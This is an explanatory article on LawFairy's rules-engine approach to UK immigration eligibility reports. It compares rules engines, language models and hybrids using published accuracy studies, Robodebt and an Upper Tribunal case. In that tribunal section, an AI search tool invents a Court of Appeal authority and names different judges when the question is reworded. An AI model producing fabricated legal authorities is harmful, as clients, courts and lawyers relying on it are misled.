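Some rules are easy to misread. If a Skilled Worker's contract is for more than 48 hours a week, only the pay for the first 48 normally counts towards the general threshold. In the Home Office's example, someone who works 60 hours a week at £15 an hour earns £46,800 a year, but only £37,440 counts. A program that overlooked the cap would wrongly find that the salary exceeded the £41,700 threshold. It would also be wrong to apply the cap when checking the going rate, because the full hours count there.

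Official examples like this one make good tests because someone outside the firm has already worked out the answer. Scotland's Migration Service publishes another, for an electrical engineer who counts as a new entrant. Under the Home Office's April 2026 table, the engine should return a minimum salary of £41,100, which is 70% of the going rate. Tests are less useful when the person who encoded a rule also writes them, because someone who misread the rule will probably repeat the mistake in the expected answer.

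A missing exception is harder to find. An engine that contained only option A would handle the 35-year-old network engineer correctly but wrongly reject the 25-year-old. If all the test cases involved older applicants, the engine would pass every one. Testers can address this by going through the rules paragraph by paragraph and writing at least one case for each exception. Cases the Home Office has already decided are also valuable, because real applicants have circumstances that a tester might not think to invent. A missing exception may also go unnoticed once the engine is in use, because clients it wrongly rejects may never apply and so never learn that they qualified.

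An out-of-date threshold is easier to catch. Irwin Mitchell's *Appendix Skilled Occupations of the Immigration Rules contains a number of errors* (2024) records that the general threshold rose to £38,700 in April 2024. A salary of £40,000 would have met that threshold but falls short of today's £41,700. A tester can enter the same facts with application dates just before and just after each change, and the result should change on the right day. Past versions of the rules are available in UK Visas and Immigration's *Immigration Rules archive* (2026), including one that lasted only from 29 October to 29 November 2026.

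Terms that require judgement need a different kind of test. For example, to qualify for one of the salary discounts for people with a PhD, an applicant needs the employer to give a "credible explanation" of how the degree is relevant to the job. A tester could show the same explanation to several immigration lawyers. If they disagreed about whether it was credible, the correct output would be a referral to a lawyer, and the engine would fail the test if it gave a definite yes or no.

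The immigration rules themselves sometimes contain errors. Irwin Mitchell reported that in August 2024 the Home Office admitted that some of the going rates in the rules were far too high, and published guidance with the correct ones. An engine that copied the official table exactly would have rejected people whose pay met the correct rates.

SW 14.3B, a rule from April 2026, raises a similar difficulty. It requires employers to pay Skilled Workers enough in each pay period, and the Home Office made this a condition of eligibility. Mondaq's *Analysis Of Spring 2026 UK Immigration Rule Changes For Employers* (2026) points out that nobody can meet this condition when they apply, because the pay periods have not happened yet. The rule also seems to refer to the wrong paragraph. It would be safer for a programmer to mark SW 14.3B as doubtful and have a lawyer decide how to treat it than to encode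 the text literally or guess what the Home Office meant, because a guess hidden in the code would look like settled law in the client's report.

### Keeping up with the law

Panasar told Artificial Lawyer that when the firm updates its encoded logic, the system "immediately reflects those changes". But applying a change to every application immediately would often be wrong. The September 2026 Home Office statement brought in changes on 8 October, 29 October, 30 November and 9 December. For many of these changes, the old rules still apply to applications made before the start date. A rules engine therefore has to keep several versions of a rule and select one by the date of application. The Home Office statement also lists more than 170 earlier amending statements since 1994.

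Software can highlight every difference between two versions of the rules, but someone still has to decide which differences matter. In April 2026 the Home Office converted the numbered lists in the Skilled Worker rules to bullet points. Free Movement's *Immigration Rules Appendix Skilled Worker* (2026) found no change of substance, although the comparison marked long stretches as new. Free Movement's *Caseworker Guidance* (2026) records that the Home Office also dropped the words "whichever is higher" from its description of a salary requirement for settlement. The requirement stayed the same because applicants still needed at least £41,700 and at least the going rate, and anyone who meets both figures meets the higher one. Changing £41,700 to £47,100 would be a much smaller edit but would affect far more people.

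Proposals can also cause errors, because ministers often announce changes long before they become law. This matters especially for settlement, which the government plans to overhaul. Richmond Chambers' *Earned Settlement* (2026), an article by immigration barristers dated 1 December, explains that the government has confirmed its new policy but has not yet put the general reforms into the rules.

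| Change | Status |
|---|---|
| Standard wait for settlement rises from five years to ten | Announced, not in force |
| Applicants for settlement must have minimum earnings | Announced, not in force |
| Higher standard of English for certain settlement routes | Enacted, starts on 26 March 2027 |
| Lower going rates for Skilled Workers | Planned for spring 2027 |
| Pay-period rule, SW 14.3B | In force for sponsorship certificates assigned from 8 April 2026 |

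LawFairy itself has blurred this distinction. In February 2026 the government had only consulted on doubling settlement periods, but LawFairy's announcement listed "the doubling of baseline settlement periods from 5 to 10 years" among recent changes in the law, and Panasar told Artificial Lawyer that settlement periods "have doubled". Nine months later, the Home Office's *A Fairer Pathway to Settlement* (2026) still described a current system in which most migrants on routes to settlement apply after five years. LawFairy also dated the White Paper, the policy document that first proposed the change, to November 2025, but it came out in May 2025.

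These are mistakes in publicity, and FairyLogic may well contain the correct period. That would be easy to check. A Skilled Worker who has completed five years of continuous residence and applies in early December 2026 meets the residence requirement, so the engine should return that result. If it wrongly returned a ten-year requirement, the applicant might miss the chance to apply before the rules became stricter.

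LawFairy could not finish encoding the new system yet, even if it wanted to. Lewis Silkin's *Home Office Sets Out Revised Earned Settlement Framework* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the government has not made clear whether "earnings" means gross or taxable income. Suppose someone earns £51,000 and pays £2,000 of it into a pension before tax. Their gross income would exceed the £50,271 threshold for settlement after five years, but their taxable income would not. A programmer who had to choose now would be guessing, and a wrong guess could misstate the client's wait for settlement by up to five years.

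Vanessa Ganguin Immigration Law's *Earned Settlement* (2026) said on 3 December that lawyers still expected the new rules that month. The Home Affairs Committee's *Routes to Settlement* (2026), published the next day, includes a letter in which the migration minister refers to detailed arrangements the government has yet to develop. Until the new rules take effect, an engine must keep assessing clients under the five-year rule, though it can warn them about the planned changes.

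## Collecting the client's facts and producing the report

LawFairy's engine relies on what clients type about themselves. No lawyer interviews them first, so a mistaken answer can go straight into the assessment, however well the rules are encoded.

### From questions to a report

LawFairy (2026) described the first stage as "guided case intake mapped directly to legal criteria", which means the questions follow from the rules. For example, the system needs a client's weekly hours because the going rate depends on them. The firm's announcements do not list the questions, so the example below uses an invented client to show how such a system could work.

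Ana is 35, lives in Brazil and has an offer from a company in Leeds to work as a marketing manager. The first questions would cover her nationality, where she lives and whether she has a UK job offer, because the answers rule out many routes. Her job offer leads to questions about the employer, salary, hours and duties, whereas someone joining a spouse would answer questions about the relationship. Panasar told Artificial Lawyer that the £149 report covers settlement and citizenship as well as visas, so the system also has to ask about past residence in the UK, though Ana has never lived there.

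Ana's answers must then be converted into values the rules can use. She thinks of her pay as £3,750 a month, but the rules use the annual figure, £45,000. She will work from 9.00 to 5.30 on weekdays with an unpaid hour for lunch, which makes 37.5 hours a week. Her date of birth is converted into her age on the date of application, which she can only estimate. Yes-or-no questions also need a "don't know" option. Her job title is the hardest answer to convert, because the rules require a four-digit occupation code.

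The engine tests these values against the conditions of each route. The client receives an eligibility report, a checklist of evidence and the reasons for the conclusion. Before the launch, Legal Futures reported that the system would also create some of the documents needed for an application.

The checklist should depend on the client's answers. For example, Ana needs bank statements to prove her savings only if her employer does not certify that it will support her for the first month. If a lawyer takes over, LawFairy's case file should spare the client from explaining everything again.

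### What generative AI does

Rose reported that generative AI supports LawFairy's interface but does not decide the legal conclusions. Artificial Lawyer wrote that LawFairy is not using generative AI, but that is accurate only for the conclusions.

The announcements do not specify how LawFairy uses a language model in its "interface". LawFairy might have used one to help write the questions before launch, in which case lawyers could check the wording once and every client would see the same text. The model might instead explain a question to a client who is stuck, or convert a client's own description into values for the engine.

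Turning descriptions into values would carry the most risk, because a model that fills in the facts can change the result without deciding any legal question. If a client writes "I moved to London in spring 2022", the model might record 1 March or 1 May, and the settlement calculation would start from that date. The same description could therefore lead to different results, even if Panasar's promise that the same facts always produce the same result remained true. To prevent this, the system could show clients every recorded value and ask them to confirm it before the engine runs.

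### When the job title and the duties disagree

Ana's job title suggests occupation code 2432, which includes marketing managers. But she says she will run email campaigns, write advertisements and report the results to a head of marketing, who sets the strategy and controls the budget. Those duties sound more like a marketing executive's, code 3554. The table compares the two codes, using the going rates in the Home Office's list of skilled occupations and assuming that Ana qualifies for no salary discount and has never held a Skilled Worker visa.

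| | Code suggested by her title | Code suggested by her duties |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation code | 2432 | 3554 |
| Is £45,000 at least the £41,700 threshold? | Yes | Yes |
| Going rate for 37.5 hours | £50,100 | £33,400 |
| Is £45,000 at least the going rate? | No | Yes |
| Skill level | Higher | Medium |
| Can an employer sponsor a new applicant? | Yes | Yes, until the shortage list expires |
| Result | Fail | Pass, with a deadline |

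Ana is £5,100 short if she is assessed by her job title, but for a few more weeks she passes if she is assessed by her duties. Since July 2025, employers have been able to sponsor new applicants for medium-skilled jobs only in limited cases. One is when the job is on the Temporary Shortage List, which includes advertising and marketing associate professionals, according to Legit.ng's *UK Lists 70 Jobs With Shortage of Workers for Foreigners to Apply*. Morris (2026), an immigration solicitor, wrote in November that the list applies only if the employer assigns the certificate of sponsorship, its formal record of the job offer, before 31 December 2026. The government had not yet confirmed a replacement. A good report for Ana in early December would therefore include that deadline.

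The opposite mistake is more harmful. Suppose the company called Ana a marketing executive but expected her to set the strategy and control the budget. A report based on her title would wrongly show that she qualified, and she might pay for an application that the Home Office then refused. Her employer could also lose its sponsor licence. Irwin Mitchell's *A costly mismatch* quotes Home Office guidance under which it is a mandatory ground for revocation if a sponsored worker's role does not match the occupation code, unless the change of role is a permitted one.

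Some titles are even less informative. A "project manager" earning £46,000 for a 37.5-hour week would meet the going rate in construction (£44,300) but not in engineering (£51,900), business and finance (£56,500) or IT (£58,200). If the person were really doing the work of a project support officer, the salary would exceed the £33,900 going rate, but a new applicant would normally still fail because that job is medium-skilled and is not on the shortage list.

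The government page *Skilled Worker visa* directs people who don't know their code to an official search tool. LawFairy has its own search tool, which is free and doesn't require an account. Panasar said it goes "beyond keyword matching" to check whether a role fits a code, but he gave no figures for its accuracy.

Matching duties to a code takes some judgement whichever tool the client uses. The law firm DavidsonMorris (2026) advises employers to look at the role as a whole instead of counting tasks, and to ask the hiring manager what the person will spend their time doing. A questionnaire that let Ana tick her duties and then chose the code with the most ticks would go against that advice. It would be better to ask how she will divide her week, who controls the budget and whether anyone will report to her. If her answers fit two codes about equally well, the report should show the result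 under both and refer the question to a lawyer.

The employer makes the final choice of code. If it has already assigned a certificate, Ana should enter the code shown on it. If LawFairy's search returns a different code, she should ask her employer why the two differ before she applies.

### Why a wrong fact is hard to spot

If Ana entered only her title and the system accepted code 2432, her report would cite the right rule and going rate for that code and get the arithmetic right, but its conclusion would be wrong. A lawyer could confirm every step in the audit trail without noticing, because the trail shows only how the engine used the fact. More testing of the engine would not help either. Someone has to check the client's answers, and how to check them depends on the kind of mistake.

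Some clients misunderstand the question. The network engineer in the earlier salary example might leave out a paid half-hour lunch break and enter 37.5 hours a week, although the employer states 40. The £46,000 salary would then appear to pass when it should fail. The system can reduce this risk by asking for the hours in the contract, asking separately about breaks, and querying any mismatch.

Some clients cannot remember exact dates. Suppose a man applying for settlement has records of 172 days abroad in one 12-month period and also remembers a trip of "about a week" in the same period. He passes if that trip took eight whole days, which brings his total to 180, but fails if it took nine. The firm should run the assessment with both the shortest and longest plausible trips. If both give the same result, the exact dates do not matter. Here the results differ, so the report should tell him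 that the outcome depends on the trip and that he needs to find boarding passes or passport stamps.

Omitted history is harder to detect. A client may leave out an old refusal because it was only for a tourist visa, or a short overstay because it is embarrassing. Direct questions help if the client has to choose an answer. A timeline also helps, because if one visa ended in June and the next began in September, the system can prompt the client to say where they were in between. These checks will not expose someone who consistently hides a refusal, but the client can request their Home Office records and compare them with the answers.

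Documents can also contradict what the client enters. Ana's offer letter might list a salary of £45,000 while her contract divides it into £41,000 in basic pay and a £4,000 bonus. Only the basic pay counts, so she would miss the £41,700 threshold. LawFairy's checklist tells clients which documents to collect, but its announcements do not mention software that compares them with the client's answers. The contradiction might go unnoticed until a solicitor or Home Office caseworker reads the contract. Clients can avoid this by collecting their documents first and answering from them. This may also save them money, because Panasar quoted £149 for a single report and did not say whether a client could correct an answer and run it again for free.

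### Vulnerable users

LawFairy tells users it detects as vulnerable to seek advice earlier, which is sensible because some people should not work through an online form alone. For example, someone leaving an abusive partner may be unable to get to their documents, or may have shared a computer with that partner.

LawFairy has not explained how it detects vulnerability. A system could ask directly about abuse, age or illness, or look for answers that suggest a problem, such as a marriage that ended shortly before a visa was due to expire. Either method could still miss someone who is afraid to disclose abuse. Jenks told Thomas that users can bring in an adviser "at any stage with a single click", but this helps only people who realise they need one.

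### The system for undocumented children

LawFairy developed a system for KIND UK with Hogan Lovells and Central England Law Centre. Global Legal Post's *Hogan Lovells partners with LawFairy to offer pro bono support* describes it as a tool for charities and their advisers. Less is public about LawFairy's consumer questionnaire than about who uses this system.

Hogan Lovells explained that the applicant answers the questions, the system flags where specialist legal advice is needed, and advisers then use its report to sort cases. A KIND spokesperson said the system would support the early evaluation of referrals, as well as training and casework.

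The announcement does not list the questions, but they probably include where the child was born and the parents' immigration status at the time, since British nationality often depends on these facts. A teenager may not know the answers and may be unable to get them from an absent parent. At a charity, an adviser can look for a birth certificate or call a relative before anyone relies on the report. A consumer who buys the £149 assessment must do this alone or pay a lawyer. The consumer service could therefore produce more errors, even if the system works well for charities.

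LawFairy and its partners have not published results for the system, such as how many children have used it or how often lawyers agreed with its reports. The 98% success rate in Hogan Lovells' announcement is for KIND's own UK casework, counting only cases that have reached an outcome, and does not measure the software's accuracy.

KIND works on about 500 UK cases a year, or one for every 430 of the country's estimated 215,000 undocumented children. John Glanville of Central England Law Centre said such a system would let the sector handle many more requests despite a "continuing collapse" in the number of qualified advisers since 2010. That seems plausible for the first stage, when staff sort requests. But children whose cases the system flags will need a specialist, so the shortage of advisers will still limit how many get help.

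### How to read an eligibility report

LawFairy's announcements do not include a sample report. Whatever its layout, readers should make these checks before acting on one:

- Compare the recorded facts with original documents, starting with any that are close to a limit. Ana should check her occupation code and basic pay first, while someone applying for settlement should start with travel dates.
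- Find the date of the law that the engine applied and compare it with the planned application date. DavidsonMorris' *Statement of Changes to the Immigration Rules HC 584 3 September 2026* (2026) lists the Skilled Worker, Visitor and Student routes among those affected by the September changes, most of which took effect on 8 October. A report produced in September could therefore be out of date for an application in mid-October, even if the client's circumstances were the same.
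- Look for conditions that the engine did not assess. Ana's salary and occupation code might both pass, but the Home Office could still doubt that the job is genuine. If the report does not mention a condition, the reader should not assume that the client meets it.
- Read any points marked for a lawyer before paying the application fee. If there are none, the case may still contain a problem that the system's designers did not anticipate.

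## Choosing between fixed rules and a language model

LawFairy uses a rules engine. A charity or law firm that wanted to offer its own visa assessments could instead give a language model the current immigration rules and a client's facts, then ask which routes are open. Or it could build a hybrid like Garfield's, in which a deterministic system controls a language model.

### Three designs compared

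| | Rules engine | Language model with the current rules | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of building | High: lawyers and programmers encode and test every rule | Low at first: collect the rules, write instructions, test the answers | High: encode the rules, then connect and test the model |
| Cost of updating | Edit and retest each rule that changes | Replace the text, and retest whenever the law or the model changes | Edit the rules, and retest the model when it changes |
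| Coverage | Encoded rules with definite conditions | Any question a client can put into words | Encoded rules, with facts and documents in ordinary language |
| Typical error | A missing exception or old threshold, repeated for every client it affects | An overlooked exception, with a convincing explanation | A misread fact, to which the system applies the right rule |
| How to find it | Test each rule and exception, and trace wrong results | Compare answers with decided cases, or have a lawyer check them | Compare the recorded facts with the client's documents |

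The designs differ most in how much work they take to build. Five years passed between LawFairy's incorporation and its authorisation. Philip Young, the commercial litigator who co-founded Garfield, told Legal Futures in 2025 that he had spent two years building and testing it. His team of about 15 included four solicitors and a barrister. A developer could probably get a language model to answer questions using the immigration rules within days, although testing it properly would take much longer.

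Running costs hardly matter, because both options cost very little compared with LawFairy's £149 fee. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) puts the cost of one assessment at about two US cents with GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, and at almost nothing with the rules engine made by Aethis, the company that produced the study. Aethis is piloting its engine in UK immigration work, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison.

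The company that supplies a language model can change it, so keeping the model up to date may take more than replacing old rules with new ones. Simpson and colleagues ran a test of 68 cases in March 2026 and repeated it in April with the same instructions and the same model names. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, went from 61 correct answers to 67, while the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 62 to 60. The drop could be due to chance, but the improvement is harder to attribute to chance. OpenAI also withdrew one of the models, GPT-5.3, between the two rounds. A firm that relied on such a model would have to keep retesting it even when the law did not change. It could avoid this by running a downloadable model on its own computers, where nobody else can alter it.

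A language model covers the widest range of questions. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports Australian commentators' view that only prescriptive rules translate readily into code, and that provisions requiring judgement need a human decision-maker. A language model will still answer questions about those provisions. If a client asks whether the Home Office will find an explanation credible, the model can set out sensible considerations, but its answer is a guess about what a caseworker will decide.

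### How Garfield's hybrid works

A business starts by uploading an unpaid invoice and any contract. Garfield checks whether the time limit for suing has passed and looks at company records to see whether the debtor is solvent. The business can then send a polite reminder for £2 or a formal letter before legal action for £7.50, after reviewing the facts in the letter. If the debtor replies, Garfield asks for any further information it needs and drafts a response. Garfield can then issue a claim, ask for judgment if the debtor ignores the claim, and prepare the documents for a trial.

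Young told Thomas that the deterministic part of the system has overall control, which greatly reduces hallucinations. Court procedure suits this arrangement because it is mostly fixed steps and deadlines. Rules can determine the next step, while the language model handles letters and documents whose exact wording no programmer could predict.

The rules cannot correct a fact that the model misreads. If the model gets the date on an invoice wrong, the rules will calculate the time limit from the wrong day. The business can catch this when it reviews the facts, but it is less able to judge whether a legal argument in a draft is sound. Young said a lawyer checks documents created with the language model's help before they go out.

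LawFairy is a hybrid in a limited sense. Panasar wrote in a LinkedIn post, quoted by Global Legal Post, that language models operate "inside that structure rather than driving outcomes themselves". Garfield's founder could say much the same, but Garfield's model drafts documents for legal disputes, whereas LawFairy's supports the interface.

### Panasar's argument against language models

In February 2026 the Law Gazette quoted Panasar as calling probabilistic AI "fundamentally unsuitable for regulated legal work, where an outcome is either right or wrong". Together with his other statements, this makes an argument in four steps:

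1. An outcome in regulated legal work is either right or wrong.
2. A language model gives the answer that is statistically likely.
3. A likely answer can be wrong, so language models are unsuitable for this work.
4. Fixed rules give the same answer every time and show how they reached it, so they are suitable.

Much of what LawFairy covers has right and wrong answers. For example, someone who spent 210 days abroad in 12 months exceeded the 180-day limit. But two competent caseworkers could disagree about whether an employer's explanation is credible. Nick Leale of CM Murray told Global Legal Post that law is "fundamentally interpretative", because people often have to apply apparently clear rules to facts that nobody foresaw.

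People can disagree even when they have precise instructions. In *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026), two annotators used the same definitions to decide whether contract clauses logically supported, contradicted or left open various statements. They agreed 81% of the time, and differed mostly over whether a conclusion needed an assumption that the contract did not state.

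Panasar's more careful statements avoid this objection. He told Global Legal Post that the law contains "vast areas governed by precise rules", which is a narrower claim than saying all regulated work has right and wrong outcomes. Jenks likewise told Thomas that a large proportion of immigration cases are rule-based and the rest need human judgement. He gave no figure, so it is hard to say how much immigration work the argument covers.

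The claim that language models give likely answers correctly describes how they produce text, but not how often they are wrong. A model could choose likely words and still be right in 999 cases out of 1,000, which would be better than many human advisers. We would need experiments to find out whether models come close to that.

### How well models apply rules they can read

Simpson and colleagues tested language models on the requirements to know English and know about life in the UK for British citizenship by naturalisation. They supplied the rules and sorted each applicant's details into labelled fields. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered all 99 cases correctly, but GPT-5-nano, a much cheaper model, got only 21 of the 43 English-language cases right.

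The models did worse on an invented spacecraft crew law with exceptions to exceptions. Crew members needed 500 flight hours and a licence. People aged 60 or over were exempt, but not on orbital missions. Anyone with 1,000 hours was exempt regardless of age or mission. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly rejected a 59-year-old who had 1,000 hours but no licence, apparently because it treated the experience exemption as if it also depended on age.

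Opus 4.6 got seven of these 68 cases wrong, all by rejecting someone who qualified. The researchers then ran each of the seven cases ten times, and it gave the wrong answer all 70 times. Its errors on these cases were consistent, which doesn't fit the usual contrast between consistent rules and erratic language models. When told to consider each exemption separately, it wrongly approved 20 people, and its correct answers fell from 61 to 44.

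By April, Opus 4.6 had improved to 67 out of 68, and the newer Claude Opus 4.7 got all 68. Developers have released more models since then, so the March score doesn't show how well the best models available in December 2026 perform. Nested exceptions are still worth testing because immigration rules contain many of them.

The Aethis engine scored 100% throughout, which was almost guaranteed because the researchers used its own encoded rules as the answer key. The score shows that the engine followed those rules, but it cannot show that the rules encode the law correctly.

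Supplying a language model with the current rules largely answers a different objection, that such models learn from old text and so give outdated law. *Evaluating RAG for French immigration law* (Abtout, Delaunay and Rakoczy, 2026) tested this with 52 invented applicants for French residence permits. It compared the answers of two sizes of Qwen3.5, a family of models released in early 2026, with and without passages that a search system had retrieved from French legal sources.

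With the passages, the larger model's accuracy in choosing the type of permit rose from 50% to 75%, and the smaller one's from 31% to 58%. Getting the whole recommendation right was much harder, because it also required identifying the specific category within that type, whether the application was a renewal and whether the person needed a visa. The larger model got everything right for 25% of applicants from memory and 35% with the passages. These were fairly small models, and leading commercial ones might do far better. But any system of this kind depends on its search, because a model cannot apply an exception that the search failed to retrieve.

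Models may also rely on the rules they remember even when they are given new ones. Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, tested this on SARA, a set of 376 invented cases about simplified US tax law. They changed numbers in the tax rules and gave the models the new version. GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025, fell from 96% to 83% accuracy on yes-or-no questions involving calculations.

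That does not prove that GPT-5.2 was applying the old rules. Kordjamshidi and colleagues found signs that it had seen much of the original test during training, which may have inflated its 96% score. GPT-4.1, an older model with less apparent exposure to the test, scored 80% before the change and 81% after it. Under either explanation, buyers of such a system may find that a high score on a published test does not carry over when the rules change.

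### Adding a solver

The same researchers tested a hybrid in which the language model translated each case into formal facts and a Prolog program applied the tax rules. People had encoded the rules beforehand, much as LawFairy's designers encode immigration law. Using this hybrid, GPT-5.2 scored 96% on the original yes-or-no questions involving calculations and 94% after the rules changed. On questions that asked for an exact amount of tax, it scored 88%, up from 73% without Prolog.

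The hybrid was worse at questions that depended on concepts instead of calculations, such as whether someone counted as a dependant. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from late 2025, answered 92% of these correctly alone but only 80% with Prolog. This is probably because translating a description into Prolog forces it into a fixed vocabulary, which can lose relevant details. For visas, this suggests that a solver would help more with counting absences than with deciding which occupation code fits a job.

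In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) studied the effect of letting a system decline to answer, using the 100 SARA cases that ask for an amount of tax.

| Model and method | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 76 | 24 | 0 |
| GPT-5 encodes both rules and facts for a solver | 53 | 13 | 34 |
| GPT-5 encodes the facts, people have encoded the rules | 86 | 9 | 5 |
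| GPT-4.1 answers only if its own result and the solver's agree | 47 | 0 | 53 |

The systems in the last two rows used hand-encoded rules and worked examples of similar cases, which made a large difference. When GPT-5 had to encode the rules itself, it gave fewer right answers than it did alone, but also fewer wrong ones. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may be better at encoding law.

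With GPT-4.1, requiring two methods to agree removed every wrong answer but left more than half the cases unanswered. This could suit a law firm whose solicitors can take those cases, but it would frustrate people who had paid £149 to avoid needing a solicitor.

Jurayj and colleagues also estimated what the mistakes would cost a company that compensated its clients. They counted tax penalties, overpaid tax and $270 for each case the system declined. The average was about $299 a case for GPT-5 alone and $16 with rules encoded by hand. The first figure is very uncertain because a few large errors can dominate it, and neither includes the cost of encoding the rules. If both figures are right, the difference is $283 a case, so a company that spent $1 million on encoding would recover the money after about 3,500 cases. A similar calculation for visas would need a monetary value for the harm caused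 by a wrong report, which could include the loss of an application fee, a job or the right to stay.

Jurayj and colleagues also point out that a logic program's steps are the actual calculation, while a language model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. Accuracy scores do not measure this advantage, but it is relevant to immigration decisions, which Panasar said are about being right "and being able to prove it". This is a better argument for LawFairy's design than the remark about likely answers, because it would still apply if language models made very few mistakes.

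### Robodebt and the limits of consistency

Fixed rules are suitable only if they are the right rules. Australia's automated Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover supposed welfare overpayments, showed how much harm a wrong rule can do. As The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’* explains, the scheme compared the income people reported each fortnight with the annual income on their tax returns, and issued a debt notice without human oversight if the comparison suggested an overpayment.

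The system's error was to average annual income across the year. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for six months, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the next six. She correctly reported no income while unemployed. Her annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system would have treated her as hiding A$1,000 for every fortnight she was on benefits.

*Accountability and justice* puts the illegitimate debts at A$1.73 billion, raised against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. According to the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, the scheme had drawn heavy criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept raising debts solely from averaged income until November 2019. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024), a summary by an Australian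 financial regulator, records the inquiry's findings that the scheme produced inaccurate results and did not comply with the law on calculating income. The government later agreed to pay a further A$475 million, which The Independent reported would make the total compensation the largest in the country's history.

Robodebt's averaging gave the same answer every time, and anyone could have checked the arithmetic, but neither property helped the people who received the notices. If LawFairy misread a salary rule, the error could also repeat across cases, though it would probably do less harm. LawFairy aims to apply the law as written and cannot demand money from anyone, whereas The Independent reports that Australian officials went ahead with Robodebt despite knowing it was unlawful.

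Uniform errors are at least easier to undo. Once the Australian government accepted that averaging was wrong, it could reduce every debt based on it to zero. LawFairy's audit trail should likewise let the firm find every client whose result depended on a faulty rule. If a language model had made scattered mistakes, someone would have to reopen the cases one by one.

Sönke Lund described the danger of an exception that nobody encoded. Such an exception is harder to trace because the audit trail records only the rules the engine contains. A language model or a lawyer might identify an unusual fact that the engine's questions don't cover. Even so, Lund told Thomas that LawFairy's model offers reproducibility and traceability that human practitioners cannot guarantee.

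### False cases in the immigration tribunal

Immigration judges have already seen language models produce convincing falsehoods. The Upper Tribunal's *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), which the SRA later cited in its warning about AI, concerned two representatives who had put false legal authorities before the tribunal. ("UK" here refers to an anonymous appellant.)

In one case, an immigration adviser cited a Court of Appeal decision called *Horleston*. The decision did not exist, and the reference he gave belonged to a dispute about equal pay. He first denied using AI, then said he could not rule it out. His best guess was that he had accidentally clicked on the AI mode of a Google search.

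The judges tried Google's AI themselves, asking it which judges had decided *Horleston*. When they reworded the question, the answer listed different judges. Every judge listed in the two answers had been sitting in the Court of Appeal at the time. The answers illustrate Panasar's complaint that language models favour plausibility over correctness.

The adviser had also put client emails and Home Office letters into ChatGPT. The tribunal said this breaches confidentiality and waives legal privilege, the client's right to keep legal advice private. It added that closed tools can summarise documents without these risks. The judges did not refer him to a regulator because he had already reported himself.

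In the other case, a solicitor filed 20 pages of legal argument without checking them. His brother, a junior caseworker, had drafted them, and several of the citations were false. The tribunal referred the solicitor to the SRA. The judges said it did not matter whether the errors were made by "a hapless trainee or by ChatGPT", because the responsible lawyer had to check the document. Lawyers who apply to the tribunal for judicial review, a challenge to the lawfulness of an official decision, must now confirm that each authority they cite exists, can be found and supports their point.

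The decision only partly supports Panasar's conclusion. The judges called the use of legal AI by properly trained professionals a step forward and said current software was of "enormous benefit" in focused research. They criticised people who used general tools and did not check the results. The case also concerned the search for authorities, which a model can invent. A model given the text of the rule it must apply is less likely to invent something, though it can still misapply the rule.

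### Whether human review helps

Young is beginning to doubt that having a lawyer check a language model's work is a good safeguard against mistakes. He told Thomas that lawyers at Garfield rarely need to adjust what the system produces, and that "the human-in-the-loop might be more a risk factor than a benefit".

A lawyer's review could in principle add more mistakes than it removes. Suppose a system drafts 1,000 letters, of which ten contain a serious mistake. A lawyer who reads them all corrects eight of the ten but introduces mistakes into two good letters, reducing the total from ten to four. If better software had made only one mistake, the same lawyer would have left at least two, and the clients would have been better off without the review.

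Young has not published the figures that would show which situation Garfield is in. That corrections are rare is weak evidence, because lawyers who almost never find a mistake may stop reading closely. Garfield could find out by adding known errors to a sample of drafts and counting how many the reviewers catch. It would also need to check whether the reviewers' other changes made the drafts better or worse.

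Garfield's first trial win is only one case, so it shows little about how often the system's drafts contain mistakes. Solicitor News' *SRA-regulated AI law firm wins first court case* reports that the system prepared court documents and witness statements for a freelance consultant pursuing £7,000 in unpaid fees, and that a human barrister represented her at the hearing. Robbie (2026), in *AI law firm wins court case in legal profession first*, wrote that no lawyer had overseen the work before trial. That is hard to reconcile with Young's statement two months earlier that a lawyer checked documents created with the language model.

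The Upper Tribunal's insistence that documents be checked, whoever or whatever drafted them, supports the opposite conclusion. Daniel Lundqvist, an officer of the International Bar Association's technology law committee, made the broader point to Thomas that legal practice involves experience, interpretation and relationships with clients as well as process. A lawyer who checks a visa assessment for mistakes might also ask why the client left the country for seven months and discover an exception that nobody had mentioned.

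Young's argument is more persuasive for a £2 payment reminder than for a visa assessment, because a wrong answer about someone's immigration status may be harder to correct than a poorly worded reminder. Until a firm can show that its reviewers do more harm than good, it should keep them and focus them on the cases where a mistake would matter most.

### Which design to choose

When choosing today, the number of clients and the availability of lawyers matter more than whether a technology is probabilistic. A small charity that handles a few dozen varied cases a year would struggle to justify spending years encoding the rules. It could instead give a strong language model the current rules and have it prepare a first analysis, if a qualified adviser checked every answer against the law and the charity protected its clients' information.

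A business with thousands of similar cases can spread the cost of encoding the rules across them. If its clients mainly supply dates, salaries and other definite facts, it has little reason to let a language model decide anything. A hybrid is more attractive when clients supply contracts, letters and long accounts of their lives, provided the clients confirm the facts the model extracts.

LawFairy sells its report to members of the public who may never show it to a lawyer. They are unlikely to notice when a language model's fluent explanation skips an exception, so a rules engine is a sensible choice for the conditions it can assess. The firm must also find its own errors in encoding the rules, because most of its customers will not be able to spot them.

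## Passing the client to a solicitor, and what it costs

Someone who has bought LawFairy's £149 report may still need advice from a lawyer, which Rose reports the firm has no plans to provide itself. It passes these clients to outside solicitors, who charge separately. A client's total bill therefore depends on whether they need a solicitor and, if so, which one.

### When a case should leave the software

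Sebastian Jenks told Thomas that LawFairy's software applies the rules in cases that depend on objective criteria, and flags for human input those that depend on credibility, private or family life, or a claim for protection from serious harm abroad.

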